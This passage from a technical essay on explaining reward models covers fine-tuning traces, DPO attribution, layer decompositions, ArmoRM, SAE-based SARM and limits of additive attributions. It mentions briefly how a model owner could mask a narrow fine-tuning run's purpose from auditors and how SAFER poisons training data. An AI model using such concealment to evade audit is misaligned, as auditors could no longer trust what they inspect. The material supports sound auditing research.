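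Two techniques make the average difference readable. The first finds the words that the model associates with the difference. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The second adds a magnified copy of the difference to the activations while the model answers an unrelated request. With this addition, the same model began to recommend high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

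To measure how much this helps, the study gave the activation results to a GPT-5-based agent that could also question both versions of the model, and asked it to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. Other agents could only question the models. A grader that knew the right answer scored the descriptions. The agent with the activation results did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose and over 30 times better at identifying specific details, which means the other agents found hardly any of those details.

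The advantage is probably much smaller for a commercial assistant. The traces seem to be a form of overfitting that arises when all the training examples share a subject, and the preference data for a general assistant covers many subjects. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, though in some cases the model then learned its intended behaviour less well. An owner could also add unrelated text to hide the purpose of a narrow fine-tuning run, so an absence of traces is weak evidence that nothing is hidden. Still, an owner could offer this analysis without releasing weights, either by running it privately and publishing the list of words or by letting an auditor run it on the owner's machines.

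### Pointing to the training comparisons

None of these methods explains why fine-tuning made a change. For that, an explainer has to connect the policy's behaviour to the comparisons that it learned from. Training starts from the reference model and proceeds in small steps, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the changes made at each step. Under Direct Preference Optimization, a step of plain gradient descent on training comparison i changes the log-probability of a response y by approximately

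η × τ × (1 − pᵢ) × [gradient of log π(y|x)] · [gradient of log π(preferredᵢ|xᵢ) − gradient of log π(rejectedᵢ|xᵢ)]

Here η is the step size, pᵢ is the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns at that step to the annotator's choice, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. This dot product is positive if the weight changes that favour the preferred answer also favour y. A comparison's contribution to the log-ratio is the sum of these amounts over every time training used that comparison. The sum is approximate, and the widely used optimisers that rescale each weight's step need a modified formula.

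As in reward-model training, the most influential comparisons are often those the policy ranks opposite to the annotators, here because each comparison's influence is multiplied by 1 − pᵢ. If two comparisons have the same gradient product, one with pᵢ = 0.2 moves the policy 16 times as far as one with pᵢ = 0.95. These influential comparisons include annotators' mistakes. If "definitely" became less likely mainly because of 40 comparisons in which annotators preferred a hedged answer, a reader can look at them and judge whether the annotators were right.

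Computing the contributions requires gradients and copies of the policy saved during training, which normally only the owner has. Searching the training data for comparisons that resemble the case in question takes less computation, but a similar comparison may not have been influential. The owner can test either result by removing the listed comparisons, repeating the fine-tuning, and checking whether the behaviour disappears. This test should use several random seeds because the outcome of fine-tuning varies by chance. The explanation consists of examples that people can read, but it discloses training data instead of weights, which is a problem if the data include users' private conversations.

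## Decompositions the owner computes inside the reward model

An owner who can't publish training data can instead decompose a reward model's score inside the network and publish the resulting contributions. The calculation requires the weights, but the result can be a short table.

### A score as a sum over layers

Most reward models are transformers, the kind of neural network used for language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token, and each layer updates the list in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from other tokens. The second, a small network called an MLP, processes each token separately. Each step adds its output to the list without erasing what was there, so the final list for the last token is a sum:

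h = h₀ + sum over layers l of (attnₗ + mlpₗ)

where h₀ is the token's embedding. The scalar head computes r = w_r · h + b, where w_r is the head's list of weights and b is a constant. Multiplying out gives

r = w_r · h₀ + sum over layers l of (w_r · attnₗ + w_r · mlpₗ) + b

A model with 32 layers has 65 contributions plus the constant b. To explain why one response scored above another, the owner subtracts one set of contributions from the other, and b cancels. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library whose tools are all built on this sum.

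Suppose that the list has only two numbers, the head's weights are 2 and −1, and b is zero:

| Source | Numbers added to the list | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Layer 1 | (0, 2) | −2 |
| Layer 2 | (3, 1) | 5 |
| Total | (4, 4) | 4 |

Real transformers also divide the final list by a measure of its size before it reaches the head. The contributions add up to the actual score only if the owner divides each one by that same measure. The measure depends on every layer, so no contribution is fully independent of the rest. Nadaf leaves the rescaling out when computing contributions and calls the resulting inconsistency small. An owner should publish the total of the contributions next to the model's actual score so readers can see any difference.

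The larger problem is that "the MLP in layer 31 added 5.6 points" means nothing to most readers. The owner can get contributions with readable names by training the head on named ratings or by dividing the list into features that people can describe.

### ArmoRM: a head with named outputs

ArmoRM predicts 19 separate ratings and combines them into one score. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built it by freezing the layers of an ordinary reward model based on Llama-3 8B and training a new head on ratings from eight datasets (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). The ratings cover qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, safety and the readability of code. A small second network, the gate, takes only the prompt as input and gives each rating a weight that is never negative, and the weights add up to one.

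The example below uses two ratings and invented numbers. The gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 on a maths prompt and 0.2 on a prompt about explosives, and safety gets the rest:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Score for the maths prompt | Score for the explosives prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Two responses to the same prompt get the same weights, so for each prompt the last step is a scorecard with named features. Ranking the 19 ratings globally requires averaging over many prompts.

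Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of the ratings rise with verbosity. They corrected each predicted rating rᵢ by subtracting a multiple of the predicted verbosity:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity

λᵢ is chosen so that the corrected rating is uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback. The published contribution for "helpfulness" therefore includes a deduction for verbosity, which the owner should list separately. The correction removes the correlation only on average over one dataset, so verbosity may still affect scores on other kinds of prompts.

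The names can also mislead. ArmoRM's "helpfulness" predicts the rating that an annotator or GPT-4 would have given. If flattery raises that prediction, the explanation will count flattery as helpfulness. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) object in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that each of the 19 predictions is as opaque as an ordinary reward score. They also point out that collecting ratings on many qualities is expensive.

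### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder needs no ratings. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites the network's activations as a sum of a few of them:

h = sum over features i of (fᵢ × dᵢ) + c + e

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is on this input (zero for most features), c is a constant list, and e is the error, the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Putting this into the formula for the reward gives

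r = sum over features i of fᵢ × (w_r · dᵢ) + w_r · c + b + w_r · e

Each feature now has a fixed weight, w_r · dᵢ, and a value, its activation fᵢ, like income on the credit scorecard. A feature for apologies with a weight of −0.5 and an activation of 3 would contribute −1.5 points. To name a feature, the owner collects the texts on which it is most active and has a person or a language model summarise them.

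The last term is the part of the score that no feature explains. Training makes e small overall, but it gives no extra weight to the directions that matter to the reward head, so even a small error can noticeably affect the score. Unless the owner reports this term, a reader can't tell how much of the score the features explain.

Nadaf's library can calculate this decomposition, but Nadaf lists running it on a real reward model as future work. A forum post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, gives an idea of how well the features work in a reward model with about 7 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF. It uses six autoencoders that Jannik Brinkmann trained on layers between 2 and 20, with about 32,000 features each. Later layers also use these features to change the score, so w_r · dᵢ would miss much of their effect. The author therefore removed one feature at a time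 from the activations, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the new score. Doing this for every feature would have taken too long, so the author first estimated all the effects from gradients and then tested the 300 features with the largest estimates.

Removing a feature that was active on "I don't know" raised the score of a preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02. The author then used the features to write new answers. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. Answers with made-up web addresses scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. These results support the author's names for the features, since the names correctly predicted how new text would affect the score.

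The features did not account for all the differences in reward, however. Removing the five most important features for web addresses did not close the gap in reward between answers with and without web addresses. For repeated text, removing two features closed most of the gap, but removing several more still left part of it. One possible reason is feature splitting, in which the autoencoder divides one concept among many features. The author also found no edits that confirmed the names of the features for films and famous people.

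The autoencoder for layer 20 reproduced activations poorly, and the later layers' features were generally harder to interpret. The author suggests that late activations in a reward model may not be sums of a few features. If so, the reward formula above would be hard to use in practice, because it is exact only at the final layer, where activations would not decompose this way.

In the comments, one reader asked whether this was any better than reading high-scoring answers, guessing what they have in common, and testing the guess by editing. The author replied that features also show what else an edit has changed, but had not compared the two approaches. Another commenter counted links in the training data and found 940 pairs in which only the rejected response contained "https://" and 199 in which only the preferred one did. The imbalance explains why the model penalizes web addresses, and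 the 199 pairs show that the penalty sometimes leads to the wrong choice.

*SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder to look for safety features in a trained reward model. It has candidate features rated for relevance to safety, keeps the highest-rated ones, and tests them by using them to poison or clean the training data.

### SARM: scoring with the features directly

Zhang and colleagues avoid both the reconstruction error and the effects of later layers by building the autoencoder into the reward model. They make their model, SARM, in four steps:

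1. Run a Llama-3 model on about 50 million text sequences and record the activations in a middle layer at the last token of each sentence.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these activations.
3. Discard all the layers above this point and attach a new head that gives each feature one weight.
4. Freeze the autoencoder, and train the head and the remaining layers on 80,000 preference pairs.

The score is then r = sum of fᵢ × wᵢ. The largest version uses half the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, and its autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active on any input. The contributions of these active features add up exactly to the score.

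Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o name the features. It linked one with a weight of +0.00080 to calculations and programming, and one with a weight of −0.00088 to harmful advice. The weights show the direction of each effect but not its size, which also depends on how active the feature is. The ten features that they describe in detail have absolute weights between 0.00035 and 0.00089, so readers would need the activations to know which feature mattered most for a given response.

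Some of the feature names are imprecise. The texts that activated an "ethical considerations" feature include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." One sentence about reusable code is an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". In a diagram in the 2026 conference version, the example texts for a "profanity" feature include a sentence about deciding to stop swearing. If that feature has a negative weight, the model may be penalising discussion of profanity as well as its use.

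To test whether the features control the score, Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature. Scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while those for all other responses barely changed. Since the score is a weighted sum, changing one weight affects only responses on which that feature is active. The experiment therefore shows that the feature is active mainly on preferred answers to safety prompts, which supports its name. It does not show how the lower layers compute the feature's activation.

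### Accuracy compared with ordinary reward models

Both teams compared their models with ordinary reward models, using different versions of a benchmark that tests whether a model scores the better response higher:

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 19 named ratings | 89.0 | 66.5 |
| The reward model that ArmoRM was built on | Ordinary | 83.6 | not given |
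| Skywork-Llama-8B | Ordinary | not given | 71.8 |
| SARM, 4.3 billion parameters | Autoencoder features | not given | 73.6 |
| SARM, 2.7 billion parameters | Autoencoder features | not given | 64.2 |
| SARM, 2.0 billion parameters | Autoencoder features | not given | 62.5 |

ArmoRM beats the model it was built on by 5.4 points. But Wang, Xiong and colleagues also trained it on additional ratings and preference pairs, so the named ratings may not be the cause of the gain. Most of the gain was on reasoning and difficult chat prompts, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9.

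SARM scored 1.8 points higher than Skywork. It did better when several answers were equally correct but worse on safety, with 91.3 against 94.2. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the overall score fell to 68.4, so the learned features clearly help. They do not report a version with the same half of the network and an ordinary head, which would show more directly how much accuracy is lost by using readable features. The results so far suggest that the loss is small for the largest SARM.

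### Contributions compared with causes

An exact sum shows how a score was put together on one input, but not what would happen if a part changed. In the example with two layers, suppose that layer 2 adds (3, 1) only when the second number in the list is at least 3. Without layer 1, that number is 1, so layer 2 adds nothing and the score drops from 4 to 1, even though layer 1 contributed −2 points.

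Nadaf tested how often contributions and causes disagree in two models, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model and ArmoRM. Nadaf computed the contributions on about 695 pairs of responses per model, 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity. In both models, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of the 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. On Skywork, the score gap between the two responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. On ArmoRM, it reached that point between 64% and 78% of the way through, with much more variation between pairs.

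These results suggest that Skywork forms its preferences in the last few layers. To check this, Nadaf used activation patching, running the network on the preferred response while replacing one component's output with its output on the rejected response. A large change in the score means that the score depends on that component. For one helpfulness pair on Skywork, the two methods ranked the components very differently (layers are numbered from 0 to 31):

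| Rank | Largest contributions | Points | Largest effects of patching | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP, layer 31 | 5.60 | MLP, layer 0 | 30.31 |
| 2 | MLP, layer 30 | 1.90 | MLP, layer 1 | 11.53 |
| 3 | MLP, layer 29 | 0.91 | Attention, layer 0 | 6.09 |

On the correctness pair, patching instead had its largest effects in the middle of the network, and the largest was 15.75 points, from attention in layer 11.

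Nadaf then ranked all 64 attention and MLP components by the size of their contributions and by the size of their patching effects, and computed the rank correlation. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are the same, and −1 means that they are opposite:

| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
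| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Contributions were therefore useless for predicting the effects of patching, and on Skywork they were somewhat misleading. The three correlations that are significant at the 5% level are all negative. But each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, and with three qualities per model, the whole comparison rests on six pairs. The significance test treats the 64 components as the sample, so it doesn't measure whether the result would hold for other pairs. Patching all the components for one pair took about 30 minutes, while computing the contributions took about 10 seconds.

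Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy. If a late MLP fails, parallel paths can make up for it, but nothing can replace the early layers because everything after them depends on their output. The point about early layers is sound and matches the two-layer example.

The first half can't apply to the MLP in the last layer, since no later layer could compensate for it. Replacing its output at the last token should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. Yet Nadaf reports patching effects close to zero for the late MLPs with the largest contributions. This is probably because the software copies activations only at token positions that both responses have. If the preferred response is longer, its last token is never patched, and patching the final MLP at earlier positions cannot affect the score. Some of the negative correlation may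 therefore come from how the experiment handled length.

The largest patching effects are also suspicious. Replacing all of the preferred response's activations with those from the rejected one would change the score by the gap between the two responses, which averages 6.4 points for helpfulness on Skywork. Patching one early MLP changed it by 30.31 points. The patch probably mixed activations from two different texts into a combination that never occurred in training, which led to a very low score. Nadaf's library includes a check for such unnatural activations, but the paper gives no results from it.

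The ArmoRM figures have a further problem. Nadaf computed its contributions using the average of the 19 rating directions, ignoring the gate and the verbosity correction. An exact decomposition is possible for each prompt, using the direction

w(x) = sum over ratings i of gᵢ(x) × (wᵢ − λᵢ × w_verbosity)

where gᵢ(x) is the gate's weight for rating i on prompt x, and wᵢ is the list of weights that predicts rating i. An owner who publishes layer contributions for ArmoRM should use this direction and not the average.

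### Moving activations along a concept

Another of Nadaf's experiments seems to support linear explanations. To get a direction for a quality such as agreement, Nadaf subtracted the activations for texts without the quality from those for texts with it and averaged the differences. Adding multiples of this direction to the activations changed Skywork's score linearly. One unit of the agreement direction raised the score by 1.002 points, and one unit of the verbosity direction raised it by 0.911. On ArmoRM, the effects were about a hundred times smaller.

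The straight line is good evidence that a concept's effect is additive only if the change has to pass through other layers first. By default, the software adds the direction at the final layer, right before the head. Because the head is linear, adding α units of a direction v changes the score by α × (w_r · v), apart from the effect of rescaling, so any direction would give a nearly straight line. In the published results for Skywork, the slope for each of the six concepts is about 2.9 times the cosine between the concept's direction and w_r, as expected if the head alone determined the result.

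The names of the concepts are also doubtful. The confidence and hedging directions both raised Skywork's score, by 0.766 and 0.711 points per unit, although the two concepts are nearly opposites. The directions may share something else that the model rewards. When Nadaf tested actual text, Skywork scored the more confident version lower, but that test used only two pairs.

An owner could run a more informative test by adding the direction in a middle layer and comparing the resulting change in score with the change from rewriting real responses.

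### What the recipient gets and cannot verify

For each response, the recipient can get a table of named contributions and the unexplained remainder, along with example texts for every feature. These show which internal features the head used, including some an outsider might not think to test.

The recipient can check that the contributions add up to the stated score. With query access, they can also confirm that score and test whether the feature names are accurate. For example, if the table lists an apology as lowering the score by 1.5 points, removing the apology should raise the score. The increase may not be exactly 1.5 points, because the edit may activate or deactivate other features.

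None of this shows that the individual contributions are correct. Suppose flattery contributed 2 points and helpfulness 1. The owner could publish 0.2 and 2.8 instead, and the total would still be 3. The owner also chooses the example texts and could leave out those that don't fit a feature's name.

The owner can also choose between autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues tried five dictionary sizes on a smaller model, and accuracy stayed between 62.5 and 63.9. Dictionaries of different sizes can divide the same score into different features, and the recipient can't use accuracy to tell which division is most faithful. The owner should therefore state the dictionary's size and layer, and publish the results of removing the most important features, measured on the same responses.

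An auditor working on the owner's machines could repeat the calculations, and a cryptographic proof could confirm them without revealing the weights. Checking that a feature's name is right would still require testing it on new text. Publishing every feature's activation for many responses would make that testing easier, but with enough activations and scores from a model like SARM, a reader could also solve for the head's weights.

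## Where additive explanations fail in large networks

The ethanol response in the earlier worked example has an answer (A), a disclaimer (B) and a citation (C), with Shapley values of 3, −0.5 and 1.5. These values add up to the reward of the full response, but a reader may also want to know what the response would earn without its citation, or what the citation earns alone. To get all eight rewards exactly, write a, b and c for 1 when a part is present and 0 when it is absent. Then

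r = 2a − ab + 3ac

The last two terms are interactions, because the disclaimer and the citation affect the reward only when the answer is there. Adding up the Shapley values gives different rewards for most subsets:

| Parts present | Actual reward | Sum of Shapley values | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.5 | +1.5 |
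| A, C | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| B, C | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, measure the faithfulness of an explanation by how well it predicts the output for random subsets like these:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the outputs from their mean)

An R² of 1 means every prediction is exact. An R² of 0 means the explanation does no better than always predicting the mean, and a negative R² means it does worse. Here the squared errors add up to 7 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 28, so R² is 0.75.

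Changing the contributions would not improve the fit much. The additive formula with the smallest squared error, −0.5 + 3a − 0.5b + 1.5c, has the same three contributions plus a constant, and its R² is 0.82. The remaining 18% of the variation comes from the interactions, and no additive formula can reproduce it.

Other reward models can have the same Shapley values. If the reward were exactly 3a − 0.5b + 1.5c, the contributions would be identical, but removing the citation from the full response would lower the reward by 1.5 points instead of 3. A reader who sees only the contributions can't tell which of the two models produced them.

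With three parts, an explainer can publish all eight rewards. A response of 500 tokens has 124,750 pairs of tokens and over 20 million triples, while an additive explanation has only 500 numbers. Whether the omitted interactions matter depends on their sizes and signs. If every pair added 0.001 points, the pairs would contribute about 125 points. If the signs were random, the pairs would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.35 points. Several groups have tried to establish when additive explanations must fail, and others have looked for the few interactions that matter most.

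### Questions that contributions cannot answer

People tend to read a contribution as a prediction. They expect that more of a feature with a positive contribution would raise the score, and that changing a feature with a contribution of zero would do nothing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither inference is safe for methods with two properties:

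- Completeness: the contributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each contribution depends only on that feature's own function. (This is not the same as the Shapley axiom called linearity.)

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature moves slightly from its current value, for example whether it rises or falls. The user sees only the contributions and can use any rule to answer. The theorem concerns the rule's share of correct answers when the output really rises and its share when the output really falls, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. These two shares add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin already achieves that total (½ + ½), as does always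 answering "rises" (1 + 0), so by this worst-case measure the contributions are no better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous and that the baseline includes values outside the small range in question. It also assumes that the model could be any function from a class that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of moderately sized neural networks does.

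A single feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by income alone. The baseline applicant earns 30,000 and scores 0, and another applicant earns 50,000 and scores 5. By completeness, income's contribution must be 5. Two models can both fit these scores even if one's score is still rising at 50,000 and the other's peaked at 45,000 and is falling by 50,000, so the applicant can't tell from the contribution whether a raise would help. The general proof constructs such pairs of models for any two kinds of local behaviour and any contribution.

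Explanations of text usually treat each part as present or absent, a case the theorem does not directly cover. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few distinct values. But the same false inferences still occur with parts that are only present or absent. Suppose a reward model deducts a point if a response contains only one of a pair of brackets. Adding the first bracket changes the reward by −1 and adding the second changes it by +1, so each has a Shapley value of 0. Yet deleting either bracket from the finished response lowers the reward by a point.

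The theorem describes the worst case. A single pair of models with the same contributions and opposite behaviour is enough to prove it, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not rule this out, so they also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 examples per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at predicting either result in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The problem therefore also occurs in trained networks. But none of the networks processed text, and slightly changing a pixel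 is very different from deleting a sentence.

A more useful reply, which Bilodeau and colleagues make themselves, is that an explainer with a precise question can answer it by querying the model. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, the explainer can try n random values of the feature within a distance δ and check whether the output moves by more than ε. If the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature, this test gives no false alarms and detects a sensitive feature with probability

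1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a 92% chance of detection. For ten features that may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that an over 90% chance requires roughly 20,000 queries, because the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

An explainer who only has to say what one part adds to a finished response doesn't need Shapley values. Measuring this directly often takes only two queries, one for the full response and one for the response without that part.

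### Why attention does not add up

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that transformers in particular are hard to explain additively. In an additive model of text, each token has a weight, which may depend on its position, and the output is the sum of the weights plus a constant. Attention instead averages information from the tokens, using attention weights that always sum to one.

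If a transformer reads "perfect", then "perfect perfect", then "perfect perfect perfect", its first layer averages identical items each time. That average doesn't depend on how many items there are, so the layer produces the same result for all three inputs. The next layer then also receives identical items, and the same holds for every later layer up to the output. An additive model would instead add the weight of "perfect" for each copy. Leemann and colleagues conclude that such a transformer cannot be additive unless its output is constant or depends only on the first token.

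The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the numbers a transformer uses to represent each token's position. With them, the network can in principle tell the three texts apart. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size still could not learn to undo the averaging for every possible text, but they do not prove this formally. The argument also compares texts of different lengths, so it applies more to deletion than to masking with filler of the same length.

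Reward models also differ from the proof's setup in that they usually compute the score at an end-of-text marker. If the marker pays equal attention to every token including itself, one copy of "perfect" makes up half of the average, two copies make up two-thirds, and three make up three-quarters. Repetition still has an effect, but each copy adds less than the one before, so the result is not a sum. A transformer that isn't additive over all texts could still be nearly additive for small changes to one response.

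To test the claim on real models, Leemann and colleagues created a dataset with an additive rule. They gave ten words fixed weights between −1.5 and 1.5, generated random texts averaging 15 words, and drew a positive or negative label for each text, with log-odds equal to the sum of its weights. They trained three kinds of transformer (BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, all with positional embeddings) and ordinary fully connected networks. They then tested the models on repeated copies of the word "perfect", which has a weight of 1.5. The fully connected networks' output rose by roughly 1.5 per copy, as expected, but the transformers' output stayed almost constant, and adding layers made no difference. SHAP values for BERT and GPT-2 were too high for short texts and too low for long ones.

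Texts of one repeated word are a hard test because they almost never occur among random 15-word texts, so the transformers had to extrapolate. But the fully connected networks trained on the same data handled them. Additive formulas also fitted the trained transformers' outputs poorly.

Leemann and colleagues propose a replacement called SLALOM, which gives every token two numbers. The value v is the output the token would produce alone, and the importance s determines how much it counts next to other tokens:

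F(t) = sum over tokens i of αᵢ × v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / sum over tokens j of exp(s(tⱼ))

Suppose "great" has a value of 4 and an importance of 2, and "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0. When both words are present, "great" gets a weight of 0.88 and "the" gets 0.12, so the output is 3.64. Adding "the" lowers the output from 4 to 3.64 even though "the" has a positive value. An additive explanation that gives "the" a positive contribution could not represent this decrease.

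The explainer needs only query access. For one version of SLALOM, the explainer deletes random tokens from the text, records the outputs and fits SLALOM's two sets of numbers to those outputs. Leemann and colleagues tested this version by deleting up to ten tokens from reviews and predicting the change in a classifier's output. Its squared error was up to 70% lower than the next best method's. Each explanation took 3.8 seconds with 5,000 samples, compared with 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for SHAP. SLALOM and SHAP had the same average score on a test that uses only the order of the tokens, so SLALOM's main advantage is in predicting the size of a change.

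SLALOM may suit reward models less well than these classifiers. Its output is an average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest values of the tokens present. It can therefore describe tokens that dilute each other, but not parts that score higher together than either does alone. If SLALOM were applied to the parts of the ethanol response, the answer would have a value of 2 and the citation a value of 0, so the two together could score at most 2, but their actual reward is 5.

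### Parts that earn reward only together

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies features of this kind. It calls features correlated when the target function multiplies them together, which differs from the usual statistical meaning. For example, suppose a response contains a 20-step proof and earns 1 point only if every step is present. Each step has a Shapley value of 0.05, so the explanation predicts that removing one step will lower the reward by 0.05 points, but removing it lowers the reward by the whole point. For a random half of the steps, the explanation predicts 0.5 points, but the reward is almost always 0. R² over random subsets is therefore far below zero, even though the contributions sum exactly to the full reward.

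You and colleagues prove that choosing better contributions cannot fix this. Their main theorem concerns two products that share some of their features. For every subset of features, they measure the error as the difference between the true effect of inserting the subset and the sum of its features' contributions, then add up the sizes of these errors. Finding the contributions with the smallest total error is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Every linear programme has a companion problem whose solutions give lower limits on that error, and they use one of these solutions to derive their bound. They also prove a similar theorem for deletion, where a single product of features is enough to cause failure.

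They also computed the lower bounds numerically and found that the total error grows exponentially with the number of features, as does the number of subsets. For deletions from a single product, the smallest possible total error is about 250 with 10 features and about 185,000 with 20, but the average error per subset falls from 0.25 to 0.18. The error is much larger in the cases readers are most likely to ask about. With 20 features, the contributions that minimize total error are 0.1 each, so the explanation is wrong by 0.9 whenever someone removes a single feature.

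Grouping features solves the problem in principle. You et al. prove that m groups are enough for zero error if the target function is a sum of m products. For the ethanol response, the groups are the three terms of the formula for r: the answer (2 points), the answer with the disclaimer (−1) and the answer with the citation (3). But the explainer has to find the right groups, and an arbitrary function of n parts can require up to 2ⁿ − 1 of them.

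You and colleagues also train a model that makes its predictions this way. It selects up to 20 groups, each with a fifth of the features, runs an existing network on each group separately, and adds up the weighted results. The group contributions are then exact, but the error rate rises from the original network's 9.7% to 26.7% on an image dataset, and from 31.8% to 36.6% on a reading-comprehension task. Because this is a different model, its contributions would explain an owner's decisions only if the owner used it to make them.

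### Finding the interactions that matter

Someone who wants to keep the original model can instead search for its largest interactions. Checking every combination is feasible only up to about 20 parts. Kang and colleagues extended the search to about 1,000 parts by assuming that only a few interactions have a large effect.

Their method, SPEX, writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible subset of parts. A subset's term changes sign whenever the explainer masks or restores one of its parts. The ethanol response needs six of the eight possible terms. For long inputs, Kang and colleagues found that nearly all terms are close to zero. SPEX finds the large ones as follows:

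1. Query the model on masking patterns chosen so that the terms fall into a few hundred buckets. The explainer can measure only the sum in each bucket, but since few terms are large, many buckets contain just one large term.
2. Repeat the queries with certain parts switched from masked to present or the reverse. Each switch flips the sign of a large term or leaves it alone, depending on which parts the term involves.
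3. Work out those parts from the pattern of signs, using an error-correcting code of the kind that recovers messages from noisy signals.
4. Subtract the terms found so far and search the buckets again.

The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts, but it is already about 20,000 for 100 parts.

On movie reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX predicted the output for randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than additive methods, which give each feature one number. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods gave "never" and "fails" separate positive contributions, while SPEX attributed the positive effect to the two words together. For a question with 128 sentences of background text, the largest three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

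SPEX also works on a model with secret weights. Kang and colleagues gave OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley heads away from the five people. Asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Using only the log-probabilities of "True" and "False", SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among those two words together with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. That is plausible, and an explainer could test it by rewording the question to avoid the four words.

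Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of queries about tenfold by using another regularity. When an interaction among several features is large, interactions among subsets of those features tend to be large too. They checked this in 20 samples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task by dropping one feature at a time from the largest interactions. On average, over 80% of the resulting subsets were also among the largest interactions.

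Gradient boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, learn this kind of structure well. The explainer queries the model on random masks, trains the trees to predict its outputs, and calculates the interactions from the trees without further queries. About 200 terms keep most of the accuracy. Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂(n) and 8n log₂(n) masks for n features, which is about 430 to 1,700 queries for a response of 40 sentences and about 9,000 to 36,000 for 500 tokens.

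Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than an additive model fitted to the same queries. ProxySPEX also kept improving with more queries after the additive model had stopped. SHAP did much worse than the fitted additive model, and Butler and colleagues cite results from the SPEX experiments in which SHAP's R² was below zero. One likely reason is that Shapley values must add up to the full output and are not chosen to predict random subsets, as in the example of the 20-step proof.

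SPEX can fail unless most interactions are negligible, and ProxySPEX works less well when large interactions appear without smaller ones. The pair of brackets is an example, since neither bracket has any effect on average but together they have a strong one. Neither paper tests a reward model, so an explainer should check the fit on the model being explained. Both papers also note that interactions are harder to read than single contributions. Few people will study a list of 200 terms, but an explainer can publish the single contributions with the five or ten largest interactions, and state the R² with and without those interactions.

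### Tests to run before releasing an explanation

An explainer needs only query access to find out whether an additive explanation is good enough. None of the tests below has an agreed pass mark, so the explainer should publish the results with the explanation.

#### Predicting new perturbations

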